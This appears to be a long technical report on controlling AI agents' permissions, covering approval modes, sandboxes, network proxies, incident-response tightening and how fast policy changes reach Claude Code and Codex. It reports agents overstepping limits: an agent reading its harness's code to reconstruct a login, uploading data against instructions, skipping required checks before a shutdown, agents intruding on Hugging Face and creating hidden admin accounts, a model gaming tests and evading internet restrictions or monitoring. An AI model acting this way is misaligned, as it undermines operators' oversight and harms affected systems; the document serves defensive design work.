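In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between auto mode and people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in an approval request. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, but those who met it after 50 or more requests refused it only about 5% of the time.

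The gap is probably smaller in real work, because an engineer on a live system has more reason to look than testers with no project of their own at stake. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the early and late testers worked under the same conditions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier in a test commissioned by Anthropic, and Anthropic's fixes then cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. In another commissioned test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in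 auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode, so the classifier had almost no room to improve the result.

Anthropic ran or paid for all of these tests of its own product. Later independent work is more critical of approval tools in general, and *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond what the user intended. Anthropic went ahead with the change anyway. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except that the HIPAA configuration still started with manual approval.

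OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar reviewer in Codex. The reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, such as those that would leave the sandbox. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

### Harness rules

A harness rule compares each tool call with a pattern. It returns the same result every time, however the agent justifies the call, and takes almost no compute. But it doesn't account for the call's consequences, which leads to two well-documented gaps.

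A rule matches the text of a command, not its effect. If the clinic company forbids the usual command for deleting files, a script that deletes the same files doesn't match the rule. A rule that allows commands can fail in the same way. An engineer who tires of approving Python scripts may allow every command that starts with `python`, and a Python script can do nearly anything the machine permits. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that many of these rules covered such general-purpose programs. Auto mode ignores those broad rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier.

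Listing the commands an agent may run is safer than listing those it may not. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example from the company's own settings, which let Codex run `kubectl`, a program that controls software spread over many machines, without approval if the next word is `get`, `describe` or `logs`. These commands inspect systems without changing them, but they can still disclose data. `kubectl get` will retrieve stored passwords if the account has permission to read them.

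The other gap is that a ban on reading a file may apply to one tool but not another, as with GitLab's `.env` files and Claude Code's sandbox settings. In both products, the harness gives the agent several ways to reach a file, each with its own check. An administrator therefore has to write the ban for every one of them and then test it, for instance by putting a dummy password in the file and asking the agent to fetch it in different ways.

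Rules for outside tools rely on the tools' own descriptions. Codex always asks for approval before a call to an outside tool if the tool labels the call as destructive, but that guarantee doesn't cover destructive calls without the label. Microsoft found that an MCP server could expand what it offered after Azure SRE Agent had connected to it, and that the protocol had no way to detect the change.

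### The operating-system sandbox

A sandbox checks what a running program tries to do, such as open a file for writing, rather than how a command is worded, so the same limit applies to a command and to a script that does the same thing. Any program the script starts inherits the limit too. By default, Codex uses the operating system's mechanisms to keep shell commands from writing outside the project folder or using the network.

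Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much such limits hinder agents. They gave twelve agents the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, and ran each task three times at each level of restriction. At the strictest level, the agents had no administrator rights, could write only to a few folders, and could contact only addresses on a fixed list. When a limit blocked an agent, the agent saw an ordinary error with no explanation.

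Every agent completed fewer tasks, and at a higher cost. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5's fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167.3%. Seven tasks had become impossible because they required something the policy forbade. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

The agents rarely gave up when they met a limit; more often they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a program from its source code after failing to download it. Those workarounds stayed within the policy, but an agent that responds to a refusal by looking for another route will eventually find one the administrator forgot to block.

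The losses also depended heavily on the task. Success hardly changed on the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy. Most of the additional failures came from 32 tasks whose usual solution the policy broke. Before adopting a sandbox, the clinic company could estimate its own losses by running its routine procedures inside one and counting those that fail.

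The study didn't measure how much the restrictions improved safety. The agents could write to very few places, but they could read the whole disk. A sandbox set up this way would protect the clinic company's files from damage but leave the deployment key in the settings file readable. Some sandboxes can also block reading, but the administrator has to name the files or folders to hide.

### The network proxy

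A network proxy is a program that handles an agent's outgoing traffic and decides which addresses it may contact. It can stop data from leaving even after the agent has read that data. Microsoft reports that Azure SRE Agent once needed to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the internet and uploaded the screenshot there. The screenshot was a test, but a real one could have shown customers' data. The prompt had told the agent not to do this, but the network didn't block the upload. Microsoft's rebuilt system blocks all unapproved addresses.

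OpenAI runs Codex behind a proxy that allows traffic to expected addresses, blocks some others, such as a public text-sharing site, and asks for approval when an address is unfamiliar. Other companies have to turn the proxy on. In the default settings described in *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access, but a user who enables access without the proxy lets Codex reach the whole internet.

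A list of approved addresses can fail because the owner of an internet address can change which machine it leads to between the proxy's check and the connection, so an approved name may end up pointing inside the company's own network. Codex checks for this, but OpenAI warns that the check reduces the risk without removing it. The larger weakness is that an agent can misuse an address it needs, as with GitHub's public pages. A proxy that also inspects requests, like the one that exchanges Microsoft's credential handles, can limit the agent to one repository, but it still can't judge whether the content belongs there.

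### The resource's own access control

Every request an agent makes for a patient's record, even through a script or a forgotten route, reaches the database, which checks the account's permissions. The database is therefore the most dependable place to enforce the clinic company's ban. If the agent's account can read only the view of appointment times, a query for diagnoses fails even if the prompt, the harness and the sandbox did not stop it.

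A database can identify the account making a request, but not the person behind it or their reason. If the agent uses one powerful account for everybody, the database treats a trainee's request like an administrator's. Microsoft addresses this by fitting the agent's environment to the person in the conversation. That person's role determines which tools the agent has, which systems it can reach, which memories it can see or change, and which credentials the proxy will supply. The environment can narrow that person's authority, and the agent can never widen it. Access to memory is restricted because a junior user could otherwise change how a shared agent later behaves in an administrator's session.

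The control can also be only as specific as the permissions the resource supports. Railway's servers checked the token that the PocketOS agent sent, and the token had permission to delete the volume. Where a service offers only broad tokens, the other enforcement points have to impose the narrower limits.

### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

Several of these controls can run on the same machine as the agent, where the agent may be able to alter them. The argument against this arrangement is short:

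1. Sooner or later, an agent will attempt something harmful, through its own mistake or because of planted text.
2. If the agent can change a control, the same mistake or planted text can lead it to weaken that control.
3. A control that has to hold in those cases must therefore be somewhere the agent can't change it.

In the original Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft ran the harness, the agent-written code and the credentials on one machine. The harness could inspect the agent's commands, but those commands could also inspect, modify or stop the harness. The agent used this access to read the harness's source code and reconstruct GitHub's login procedure from it. Better checks inside the harness wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the agent could have modified or stopped those too.

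The rebuilt system keeps the harness out of the agent's reach by running the agent's commands in a virtual machine, with only a narrow interface between that machine and the harness. Microsoft chose virtual machines over containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers on one computer share the core of its operating system. Davidovich and colleagues applied the same principle on a smaller scale. Their proxy belonged to the administrator's account, and the agent ran under an ordinary one.

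An agent that can edit the policy file defining its scope has, in effect, every permission the file can grant. Codex therefore keeps its own settings folder read-only, even when that folder is inside a project the agent may edit. It also protects the project's Git folder, which can contain scripts that run automatically. Central rules that users can't override, such as those OpenAI applies to its staff, are even harder for an agent to change, but they have to reach each machine before they take effect there.

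Without audit logs, people may never learn that a control failed, though the logs themselves don't block anything. An agent with write access to its own logs could delete the evidence at an attacker's request, or unintentionally while clearing old files from a full disk. The safest arrangement is for the harness to send each record to another system as soon as it is created. OpenAI exports Codex's approval decisions, tool results and network refusals this way, and its security team uses them to work out why an agent did something that looked suspicious.

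Whether an agent should be able to read the policy and the logs is less clear-cut. An agent that knows its limits wastes less time on forbidden actions, so there is usually little reason to hide the policy from it. Logs need more caution because they can contain data from other people's sessions. An agent that needs them for an investigation can have a filtered copy.

Anthropic's auto mode is meant to block actions such as disabling logs and editing the agent's own permissions. This check is useful, but it would be unwise to rely on it alone, because its classifier misses some of the actions it is meant to catch. File permissions can also protect the files that hold the logs and the agent's permissions, and they don't depend on a judgment about intent.

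### When the agent has permission and is wrong

An agent can do harm without escaping any control. Microsoft required Azure SRE Agent to complete five safety checks before it deallocated a virtual machine (shut it down and released its hardware). Once, the logging service failed when the agent had finished only three. The agent should have stopped and called a person, but it remembered a similar case in which the shutdown had been safe and shut the machine down anyway. It had the authority to do this, and the approval policy didn't cover the route it used.

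The main objection to relying on access rules is that they can permit an agent to shut down a machine but can't determine whether doing so at a given moment is wise. Microsoft argues that this depends on the operation, the target and the evidence, so the same command can be routine on a disposable test machine and disastrous on one that customers depend on.

A stricter rule would have prevented this mistake by blocking the shutdown tool until all five checks had passed. Such a rule is possible because somebody had already decided which checks mattered. When an agent tries to restart a server during an unfamiliar fault, there may be no such list, and a person or a system has to use judgment.

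For now, Microsoft lets the agent read without approval, requires approval for every change and blocks deletions. It considers this safe but crude, because a person who has to approve each step is still operating the system by hand. It is building a separate guard that will score each action by its operation, target and evidence, and let low-risk ones proceed. Microsoft describes this guard as the least settled part of the design.

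To detect that the logging service had failed, the guard would have to read the results of the agent's tools, where an attacker would plant instructions. Anthropic's auto mode classifier is protected from such instructions because it doesn't receive those results, but it would have shown only which checks the agent ran, not whether they succeeded. The guard could repeat the important checks itself, through connections that the agent doesn't control.

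Human approval remains the better choice for rare and irreversible actions. Even Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Its figures also suggest that people pay attention to some requests, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users surely reject some plans over taste rather than danger, but a plan at least gives them something to judge.

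*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval requests show whether an action can be undone. If the clinic company's agent asks to restart the production database, the request should also name the clinics that would lose service and any safety check that didn't finish. An engineer is more likely to read two such requests in a night than two hundred commands.

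## What can be tightened during an incident

An organisation writes most of its rules for ordinary work. During an incident, it may want to remove some of an agent's access, and which access to remove depends on how the agent is connected to the incident.

In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), published by the American standards institute NIST, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues distinguish containment, which keeps the harm from spreading, from eradication, which removes its cause, and recovery, which returns systems to normal. Tightening an agent's limits is a form of containment. It doesn't repair the weakness that let an intruder in or restore a deleted table. NIST (2025) counts all six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) as part of incident response, so deciding in advance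 who may pause an agent is also part of it.

### How the agent is connected to the incident

Suppose the clinics' appointment screens go blank one evening while the clinic company's operations agent is running. Any of these could be true:

| Situation | Example | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| The agent caused the harm by mistake. | It ran a clean-up script meant for staging, and the script also changed production. | Take away the action it misused, or pause it. |
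| Someone else controls the agent or has its credentials. | Planted text in an error report is steering it, or a thief has copied its database password. | Cut off its network access and revoke its credentials. |
| The agent is helping to repair an unrelated fault. | A server failed, and the agent is comparing logs to find out why. | Let it keep reading, and require approval for changes. |
| The agent is merely working nearby. | It is tidying code while engineers repair the server. | Leave it alone, or stop it from merging code. |

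Telling an agent to stop after it makes a mistake is a weak response, as the Replit freeze showed. The agent may also not detect the mistake, so it could repeat the action an hour later.

A stolen password needs a different response from planted text, because pausing the agent stops only an attacker who is steering it through text in its context. If the attacker has copied the password to another machine, they can keep using it while the agent is paused, and the pause removes a source of evidence about the attack.

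Early in an incident, the evidence often fits more than one explanation. Rows deleted under the agent's database account look the same whether the agent deleted them or someone who stole its password did. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, was investigating an unknown attacker that turned out to be a group of OpenAI's agents, which had gone far beyond their task in a cyber security test. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. A team that can't yet tell a mistake from an intruder can choose changes that contain both, such as pausing the agent and revoking its password.

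### From more logging to termination

The possible changes run roughly from mild to strong:

| Change | What it stops | What it leaves running | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More logging | Nothing by itself | All of the agent's work | Yes, but the extra records remain |
| Approval for each action | Actions that nobody approves | Anything the approval rule leaves out, often reading | Yes |
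| Removal of one resource | New access to that table, file or tool | Work on everything else, and any use of copies the agent already has | Yes |
| Read-only mode | Changes and deletions | Reading, and therefore disclosure | Yes, but a half-finished change may need repair |
| Network cut-off | Traffic to the blocked addresses | Work on the agent's own machine | Yes |
| Revocation of credentials | Every use of those credentials, by anyone | The agent, with whatever other credentials it has | No, the company has to issue new ones |
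| Pause | New tool calls | Commands that the agent has already started | Yes, but the agent's context may be out of date |
| Termination | The agent's whole session | Accounts, files and scheduled jobs that the agent created | No, and the context is lost unless somebody saved it |

The order reflects how much of the agent's own work each change interrupts. A stronger change doesn't include all the weaker ones. If the clinic company terminates its agent, a copied password still works, and if it revokes the password, a script that doesn't need it keeps running.

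Logging restricts an agent only mildly, but detailed logs can contain copies of patient data, and using models to review the agent's activity takes computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

Per-action approval works best when limited to actions that change something, because hundreds of requests to read files would soon cause approval fatigue.

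Read-only mode is hard to define because an agent that can't write to a database can still change things by sending messages. It may get another agent to make changes for it, as Clinton's incident-response agent did. If the clinic company wants a mode in which nothing changes, it also has to block messages to other agents.

Cutting off all network access usually stops the agent, unless the company leaves the model provider's address open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends leaving only that connection open by default to the organisations that test its unreleased models, with the keys for it kept outside the agent's environment. This doesn't stop information from reaching the provider.

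Revoking a credential affects every person and program that uses it. If the clinic company's reminder program logs in under the agent's account, revoking the agent's password also stops the reminders. Revocation is much less disruptive when the agent has an account that nothing else uses.

Pausing or terminating an agent leaves its earlier work in place, where the next agent can find it. When OpenAI's staff responded to the July intrusion, they had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had been using to exchange messages.

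### Rotation, rollback and break-glass access

Each of these changes except extra logging allows an agent fewer actions or requires it to get more approvals. People often take three other emergency measures at the same time, but none of them is tightening.

Rotating a credential normally doesn't change what the legitimate user can access, because the replacement has the same permissions. Hugging Face had already rotated two of the credentials OpenAI's agents took by the time OpenAI got in touch. An agent that can still read the place where a company stores its keys can read the new key too, so the company should block that access before rotating the key.

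Rollback returns software or data to an earlier state. It repairs damage, but the agent keeps the permission that let it do the damage. Anthropic had a similar problem in February 2026, when a model in training showed signs of gaming its tests. The company discarded three days of training and returned to a version saved before the behaviour appeared. It also changed the training tasks, because otherwise the model could have learned the same behaviour again.

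Break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, widens a scope beyond its normal limits in an emergency. It is granted for a short time and recorded. Suppose the clinic company's database administrator is unreachable and an engineer who normally can't open the production patients table has to repair it. It would be sensible for a second person to grant access to only that table, set it to expire after an hour, and review the log the next day.

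The company can grant an agent break-glass access in the same way, but the agent must not be able to approve its own request. If an intruder may be controlling the agent, the company should refuse, because the request may come from the intruder. The exception also needs to be prepared before the incident. In Cedar, for example, if nobody has written it into the forbid policy by then, somebody has to edit the policy while the screens are blank.

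Some changes that look like tightening also widen the agent's access. Suppose an engineer replaces the agent's write access to staging with read access to the production error log. The agent can now do less damage, but it can read something new. Progent would classify this as an expansion and request approval, which seems right because the error log may contain a password.

### A suspected leak of patient records

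Suppose a clinic calls the company to report that a list of 200 patients, with their diagnoses, has appeared on a public website. The operations agent has been running all day. It can't read names or diagnoses in production, but it can read the 200 real records that an engineer copied into staging. Nobody knows whether the list came from the agent, a thief using the agent's password, or someone else.

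The company could respond in this order:

1. Block outgoing traffic from the agent's machine, except to the system that collects its logs. A script started earlier may still be sending records.
2. Pause the agent. Terminating it might discard the context, which could show what the agent read and why.
3. Save the context and logs somewhere the agent can't reach, and let only the investigators open them, because they may contain the patients' records too.
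4. Revoke the agent's database access, in staging as well as production.
5. Lock the copied records so that only the investigators can read them. Deleting them immediately would destroy evidence.
6. Rotate every key that was on the agent's machine.

In PostgreSQL, the fourth step takes two commands on each database server:

```sql
ALTER ROLE ops_agent NOLOGIN;

SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity
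WHERE usename = 'ops_agent';
```

The first command prevents new logins, and the second closes existing connections. If they were run in the opposite order, a program could log in again between the two.

Read-only mode would not prevent a leak, which only requires reading. Requiring approval for each action would help little if it applied only to changes.

The company's support agent can open only one patient's record per conversation, so it is an unlikely source for a list of 200 patients. The company could leave it running with more logging. If the list matched the patients who had recently written in, the company would have good reason to pause the agent.

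If the logs show that neither the agent nor its account opened the copied records, the company can give the agent new credentials, return it to work and look for the leak elsewhere, perhaps on the laptop of the engineer who made the copy.

### A failed release that the agent is helping to diagnose

Suppose a new release goes out at noon and the appointment screens stop working. An engineer asks the agent, which had no part in the release, to find the cause.

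Revoking the agent's credentials would stop the diagnosis without protecting anything, since there is no sign that anyone else has them. The agent should keep reading the repository and the view of appointment times. It can also keep its write access to staging, where it can reproduce the fault without affecting a clinic.

The company should suspend rule 3, which lets the agent merge approved code into the main branch. If the release system deploys every change to that branch, a merge would deploy a fix based on the agent's first theory of the failure. The agent can propose a fix, and an engineer can decide when to merge it. Other agents working on related code should also stop merging for now, because even a harmless change would make it harder to compare the failed release with the last one that worked.

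An engineer then rolls back the release. If the screens return, the agent can continue its search in staging with much less pressure on everyone.

The agent may need a production error log outside its scope. Somebody could check the log for passwords and patients' names, then grant the agent break-glass access to it for an hour. In many cases an engineer could just as easily read the log and paste the relevant lines into the agent's prompt.

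If the agent traced the fault to code it had written the week before, it would be the likely cause of the harm as well as a helper. Its explanation might still be correct, but someone else should check it, as with the Replit agent's claims about recovery. The company should also keep the ban on merging until it knows why the person who approved the code missed the fault.

### Restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

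In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to restrict their own agents several times. Most of these agents were in research or testing, where no customers were waiting for the results, so pausing them was probably easier than pausing agents in operational use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited group of employees access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused internal access to it. Before restoring any access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and built a monitor that follows a whole session rather than judging each action alone. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false.

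OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones, but it gives no figures. It then restored limited access. OpenAI doesn't say how long the pause lasted, but by 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks and the company had noticed no serious evasion. The new design pauses one session instead of pausing the model for everybody, which is much less disruptive. Its weak point is that the user who decides whether an alarm is false is also waiting for the work.

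The restrictions around the Hugging Face intrusion came in two rounds, which OpenAI sets out in its technical report:

| Date in July | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 5 | Took a compromised package server (which supplies software to agents) offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 5–6 | Removed a shared credential from new jobs and limited the requests that agents could make to the server |
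| 7 | Resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 20 | Stopped the evaluation involved, blocked it from running again, denied outgoing network access to all jobs in the affected environment and cut off the package server |
| 23 | Reported that it had shut down all jobs using the family of research models involved, and locked away the models' files |
| 25 | Stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it |
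| 29 | Shut down one more version that it had since found |

In the first round, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a compromised server, repaired the server and let the evaluations resume after two days. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July. In the second round, OpenAI restricted the evaluation, the network and the models. The discovery on 29 July also shows that an organisation can't pause an agent that is missing from its list.

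On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had already traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, staff have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. At the time of the report, OpenAI was still building tools to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responded, and to halt all jobs of a given type at once. It also planned to specify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it.

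According to its August post, OpenAI paused its most advanced models immediately after the incident wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access in its research systems. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then checked jobs and lifted their restrictions one by one, giving priority to safety research. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for stronger isolation.

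OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended. That hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*.

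After incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations, Anthropic paused outside evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. It resumed those after adding a classifier that can block a tool call, end the task and alert a person. Outside evaluators resumed under agreed practices. Their tests run without internet access by default, and they are supposed to verify the isolation before every evaluation and use a monitor that ends any run that goes outside its scope.

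Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which models practise) for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning was running again, but some of the high-risk environments were waiting for a manual review and others for a better classifier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the next day that these were still paused. Anthropic had handled an earlier freeze in a similar way. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty, and returned each of those to use only after it was fixed.

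OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the pause covered all training, evaluation and use of the company's most capable models with tools. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it, and presented this as an early guideline. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

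Training resumed without access to the live internet. Agents can instead browse an offline collection of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI will keep the restriction until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't explained what would meet that condition. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still included the restriction in the company's approach, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

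Returning agents to work under monitoring depends on the monitoring capturing what they do. On 22 October, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

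## How quickly a tightened rule takes effect

Saving a stricter rule doesn't restrict an agent at once. Somebody first has to notice the harm and choose a response, and the saved rule then has to reach the software that enforces it. The time from the first harm to a working restriction has four parts:

**time to restriction = detection + decision + propagation delay + actions in flight**

Detection ends when an alarm goes off or a person notices the harm. Decision ends when somebody saves the change. The propagation delay is the time from then until the change applies to every running agent. Actions in flight are commands that passed their checks under the old rules and are still running.

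Suppose the clinic company's agent begins exporting the real patient records in staging at 21:00. An alert fires at 21:20, and an engineer investigates and saves a deny rule at 21:35. The agent's harness picks up the rule at 22:05, but the agent has already started another export script, which runs until 22:10. The export lasts 70 minutes, half of them after the engineer saved the rule.

In other cases, noticing the problem takes nearly all the time. Railway revoked the build credential ten hours after it was stolen in October, so a revocation that spread a few minutes faster would have made little difference.

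### Calls made after the alarm

A simple formula gives the number of tool calls an agent can still make once the alarm has gone off:

**calls after the alarm = call rate × remaining delay**

For example, an agent makes 10 calls a minute, and its harness checks a server for new rules once an hour. If the engineer saves the tighter rule immediately, the only delay left is the wait for the next check. For a rule saved at a random moment, that wait is 30 minutes on average and 60 at most, so the agent makes about 300 more calls on average and 600 at most. If the engineer takes 15 minutes to decide, those figures rise to 450 and 750.

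The harm these calls do depends on what they read. If one in 50 opens a patient's record, 300 calls expose six records. But if every call is a query that returns hundreds of rows, the same 300 calls could expose a whole table.

A company with many agents should plan for a tightened rule to take the full hour to reach all of them. If 20 agents poll hourly at unrelated times, the average wait is 30 minutes, but the last agent to poll waits about 57 minutes on average (60 × 20/21).

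The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. An agent making 10 calls a minute makes one or two in that time, and the deletion needed only one. Rules that reached every agent within a minute would still have arrived too late. Faster delivery helps against harm that builds up over many calls, such as a slow export of records, but only a rule already in force can stop a single destructive call.

### How Claude Code gets a new rule

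Claude Code's delay depends on how the administrator delivers the policy. The reading times in this table come from Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* and its guide to deploying settings on developers' machines. The call counts come from the formula, assuming 10 calls a minute.

| Where the administrator makes the change | When a running session reads it | Calls in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
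| Anthropic's web console | At the next hourly poll | 300 on average, 600 at most |
| A device policy, sent out by device-management software | At a check every 30 minutes, once the policy is on the machine | 150 on average, 300 at most |
| A settings file on the machine | When the file changes | Few, once the file is there |

The file looks like the best choice in an emergency, provided the clinic company has turned on the setting that merges the sources before the incident. By default, Claude Code ignores a deny rule in the file if the console contains any policy.

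The console can't target one group. A rule saved there applies to every user in the organisation, including the engineers repairing the fault, whereas a file can go to one machine.

Some changes take longer than the next poll to take effect. If an administrator removes an environment variable from the policy, running sessions keep it until somebody restarts them. So if the company had used the policy to give its agents a database password, deleting the password from the policy wouldn't take it away from an agent that was already running.

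Other changes take effect only after the developer approves them. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point, for instance to record every file edit. Because a hook runs on the developer's machine, Claude Code asks the developer to approve it in an interactive session. If the developer has gone home and left the session running, a new logging hook doesn't start. Ordinary deny rules don't need this approval.

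A few sessions never receive the console's policy. These include Cowork sessions, according to Anthropic, and Claude Code sessions that a developer has pointed at another company's model service. Anthropic describes the console settings as a client-side control, "not a security boundary", because a user can run a modified or outdated version of the client that ignores them.

Restarting Claude Code shortens the wait, but a short delay remains because it starts with the policy cached from its last successful fetch and fetches the current one in the background. Users can check whether a rule has arrived with `/permissions`, which lists the active permission rules, and whether the fetch succeeded with `claude doctor`.

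Other products have similar delays. GitHub (2026) says its Copilot programs take about an hour to apply updated settings, or less if the developer restarts them. Its cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, applies the changes when it next receives a task. An administrator who wants to restrict a task already in progress would therefore have to stop it.

### How Codex gets a new rule

It is harder to work out the delay for Codex. According to OpenAI's documentation as of June 2026, requirements saved in its web console apply "immediately" to the users they cover. But the same documentation describes a procedure at start-up that could delay them:

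1. Codex looks for a saved copy of the requirements on the machine. The copy carries a digital signature, so Codex can detect simple tampering.
2. If the copy is valid, unexpired and belongs to the current user, Codex uses it.
3. Otherwise Codex fetches the requirements from OpenAI, retrying if necessary, and saves a new signed copy.
4. If it still can't get them, it carries on without the requirements from the console.

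A session that starts just after a change could load the old rules from a saved copy. In February 2026, Codex's developers set that copy to expire after 30 minutes and added a background job to refresh it every five minutes.

Sessions that are already running may keep the rules they started with. *Add cloud-managed config layer support* (joeflorencio-openai, 2026), a code change that became part of Codex on 31 May, describes the delivery of settings from the cloud as "pull-based and snapshot-oriented" and adds no way to reload them. "Immediately" probably means that OpenAI's server offers the new rules straight away, not that every agent obeys them straight away. The documentation is clearer about policies sent by device-management software on a Mac, where Codex reads the change the next time it starts.

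An organisation can measure how quickly a tightened rule takes effect in its own installation. It could save a deny rule for a dummy file, have several running agents try to open the file every minute, and note when each agent first fails to open it. It should do this before an incident and repeat it after major updates, because both products' behaviour has changed several times in 2026.

### When the policy doesn't arrive

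A program fails open if it carries on without a check that it can't make, and fails closed if it stops.

Claude Code fails open by default. If it can't fetch the policy at start-up, it uses the cached copy. On a machine that has never fetched one, it runs without the console's policy, though any policy stored on the device still applies. If `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` is set, Claude Code waits for a fresh policy and exits if it can't get one. This prevents a new session from starting under outdated rules, but it doesn't protect a running session, which keeps its current rules when an hourly refresh fails. If Claude Code doesn't try again until the next hour, the maximum number of calls an agent can make before the new rule arrives doubles to 1,200.

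These sessions reach the model and the settings through the same address, so a complete network failure stops the agent. A fault in the settings service alone is more dangerous, because the model keeps answering and the old rules stay in place.

According to the June documentation, Codex continues without the console's requirements if it can't fetch them and has no saved copy. But its developers had already changed the command-line program in February to stop in that case, and they planned to extend the change to other versions. The clinic company could check what its own version does by blocking the address that supplies the requirements, clearing the saved copy and starting Codex on a test machine.

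Mistakes in the policy can also leave a gap. Claude Code drops entries it can't interpret and applies the rest, so if an administrator makes an error in an urgent rule, everything except that rule may take effect. CoCo Desktop, an agent application from the data company Snowflake, is stricter. If the policy file is malformed or unreadable, the application shows a warning and denies actions by default, according to Snowflake's *Managed settings*.

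Strict rules can also block legitimate use, as *Codex Browser blocked on Personal Pro*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, illustrates. In August 2026 a customer with a personal account found that Codex would not use its browser because it could not verify the administrator's policy, even though the account had no administrator. After trying updates, new tasks and several networks, the customer traced the fault to an old setting on the computer that pointed to a missing program. Others reported the same error on different systems, perhaps with different causes.

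Failing closed is still the better default for an agent that can change production, because a few hours without the agent do less harm than one forbidden change. For an agent that only edits documentation, failing closed would mostly create outages.

### Revoking access at the resource

An administrator can often act faster at the resource than in the harness, since the resource is one place and each harness is another machine to reach. In the clinic company's PostgreSQL database, one command takes away the agent's access to the view of appointment times:

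```sql
REVOKE SELECT ON reminder_times FROM ops_agent;
```

PostgreSQL applies a tightened rule to the agent's next query, even over a connection that was already open. The rule also applies to a thief who has copied the agent's password. A query that is already running will finish unless somebody cancels it, and the change reaches a read replica after the usual lag. The agent also keeps any access it has through another route, such as group membership.

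Tokens are slower to withdraw in many systems. A common kind contains the holder's identity, an expiry time and a digital signature. The service checks the signature itself without contacting the issuer, which saves time on every request but means that it accepts a revoked token until the token expires. If an administrator disables an account at a random moment in the life of its one-hour token, the token works for another 30 minutes on average. At 10 calls a minute, that allows 300 more calls, the same as with hourly polling.

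AWS has a way around this. An agent there usually works through a role, which is a set of permissions that it takes on by requesting temporary credentials. These last an hour by default and between 15 minutes and 12 hours if the company chooses otherwise. Nobody can cancel one set of these credentials directly, but an administrator can attach a policy to the role that refuses all credentials issued before a certain time:

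```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {
        "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-11-20T21:35:00Z"
      }
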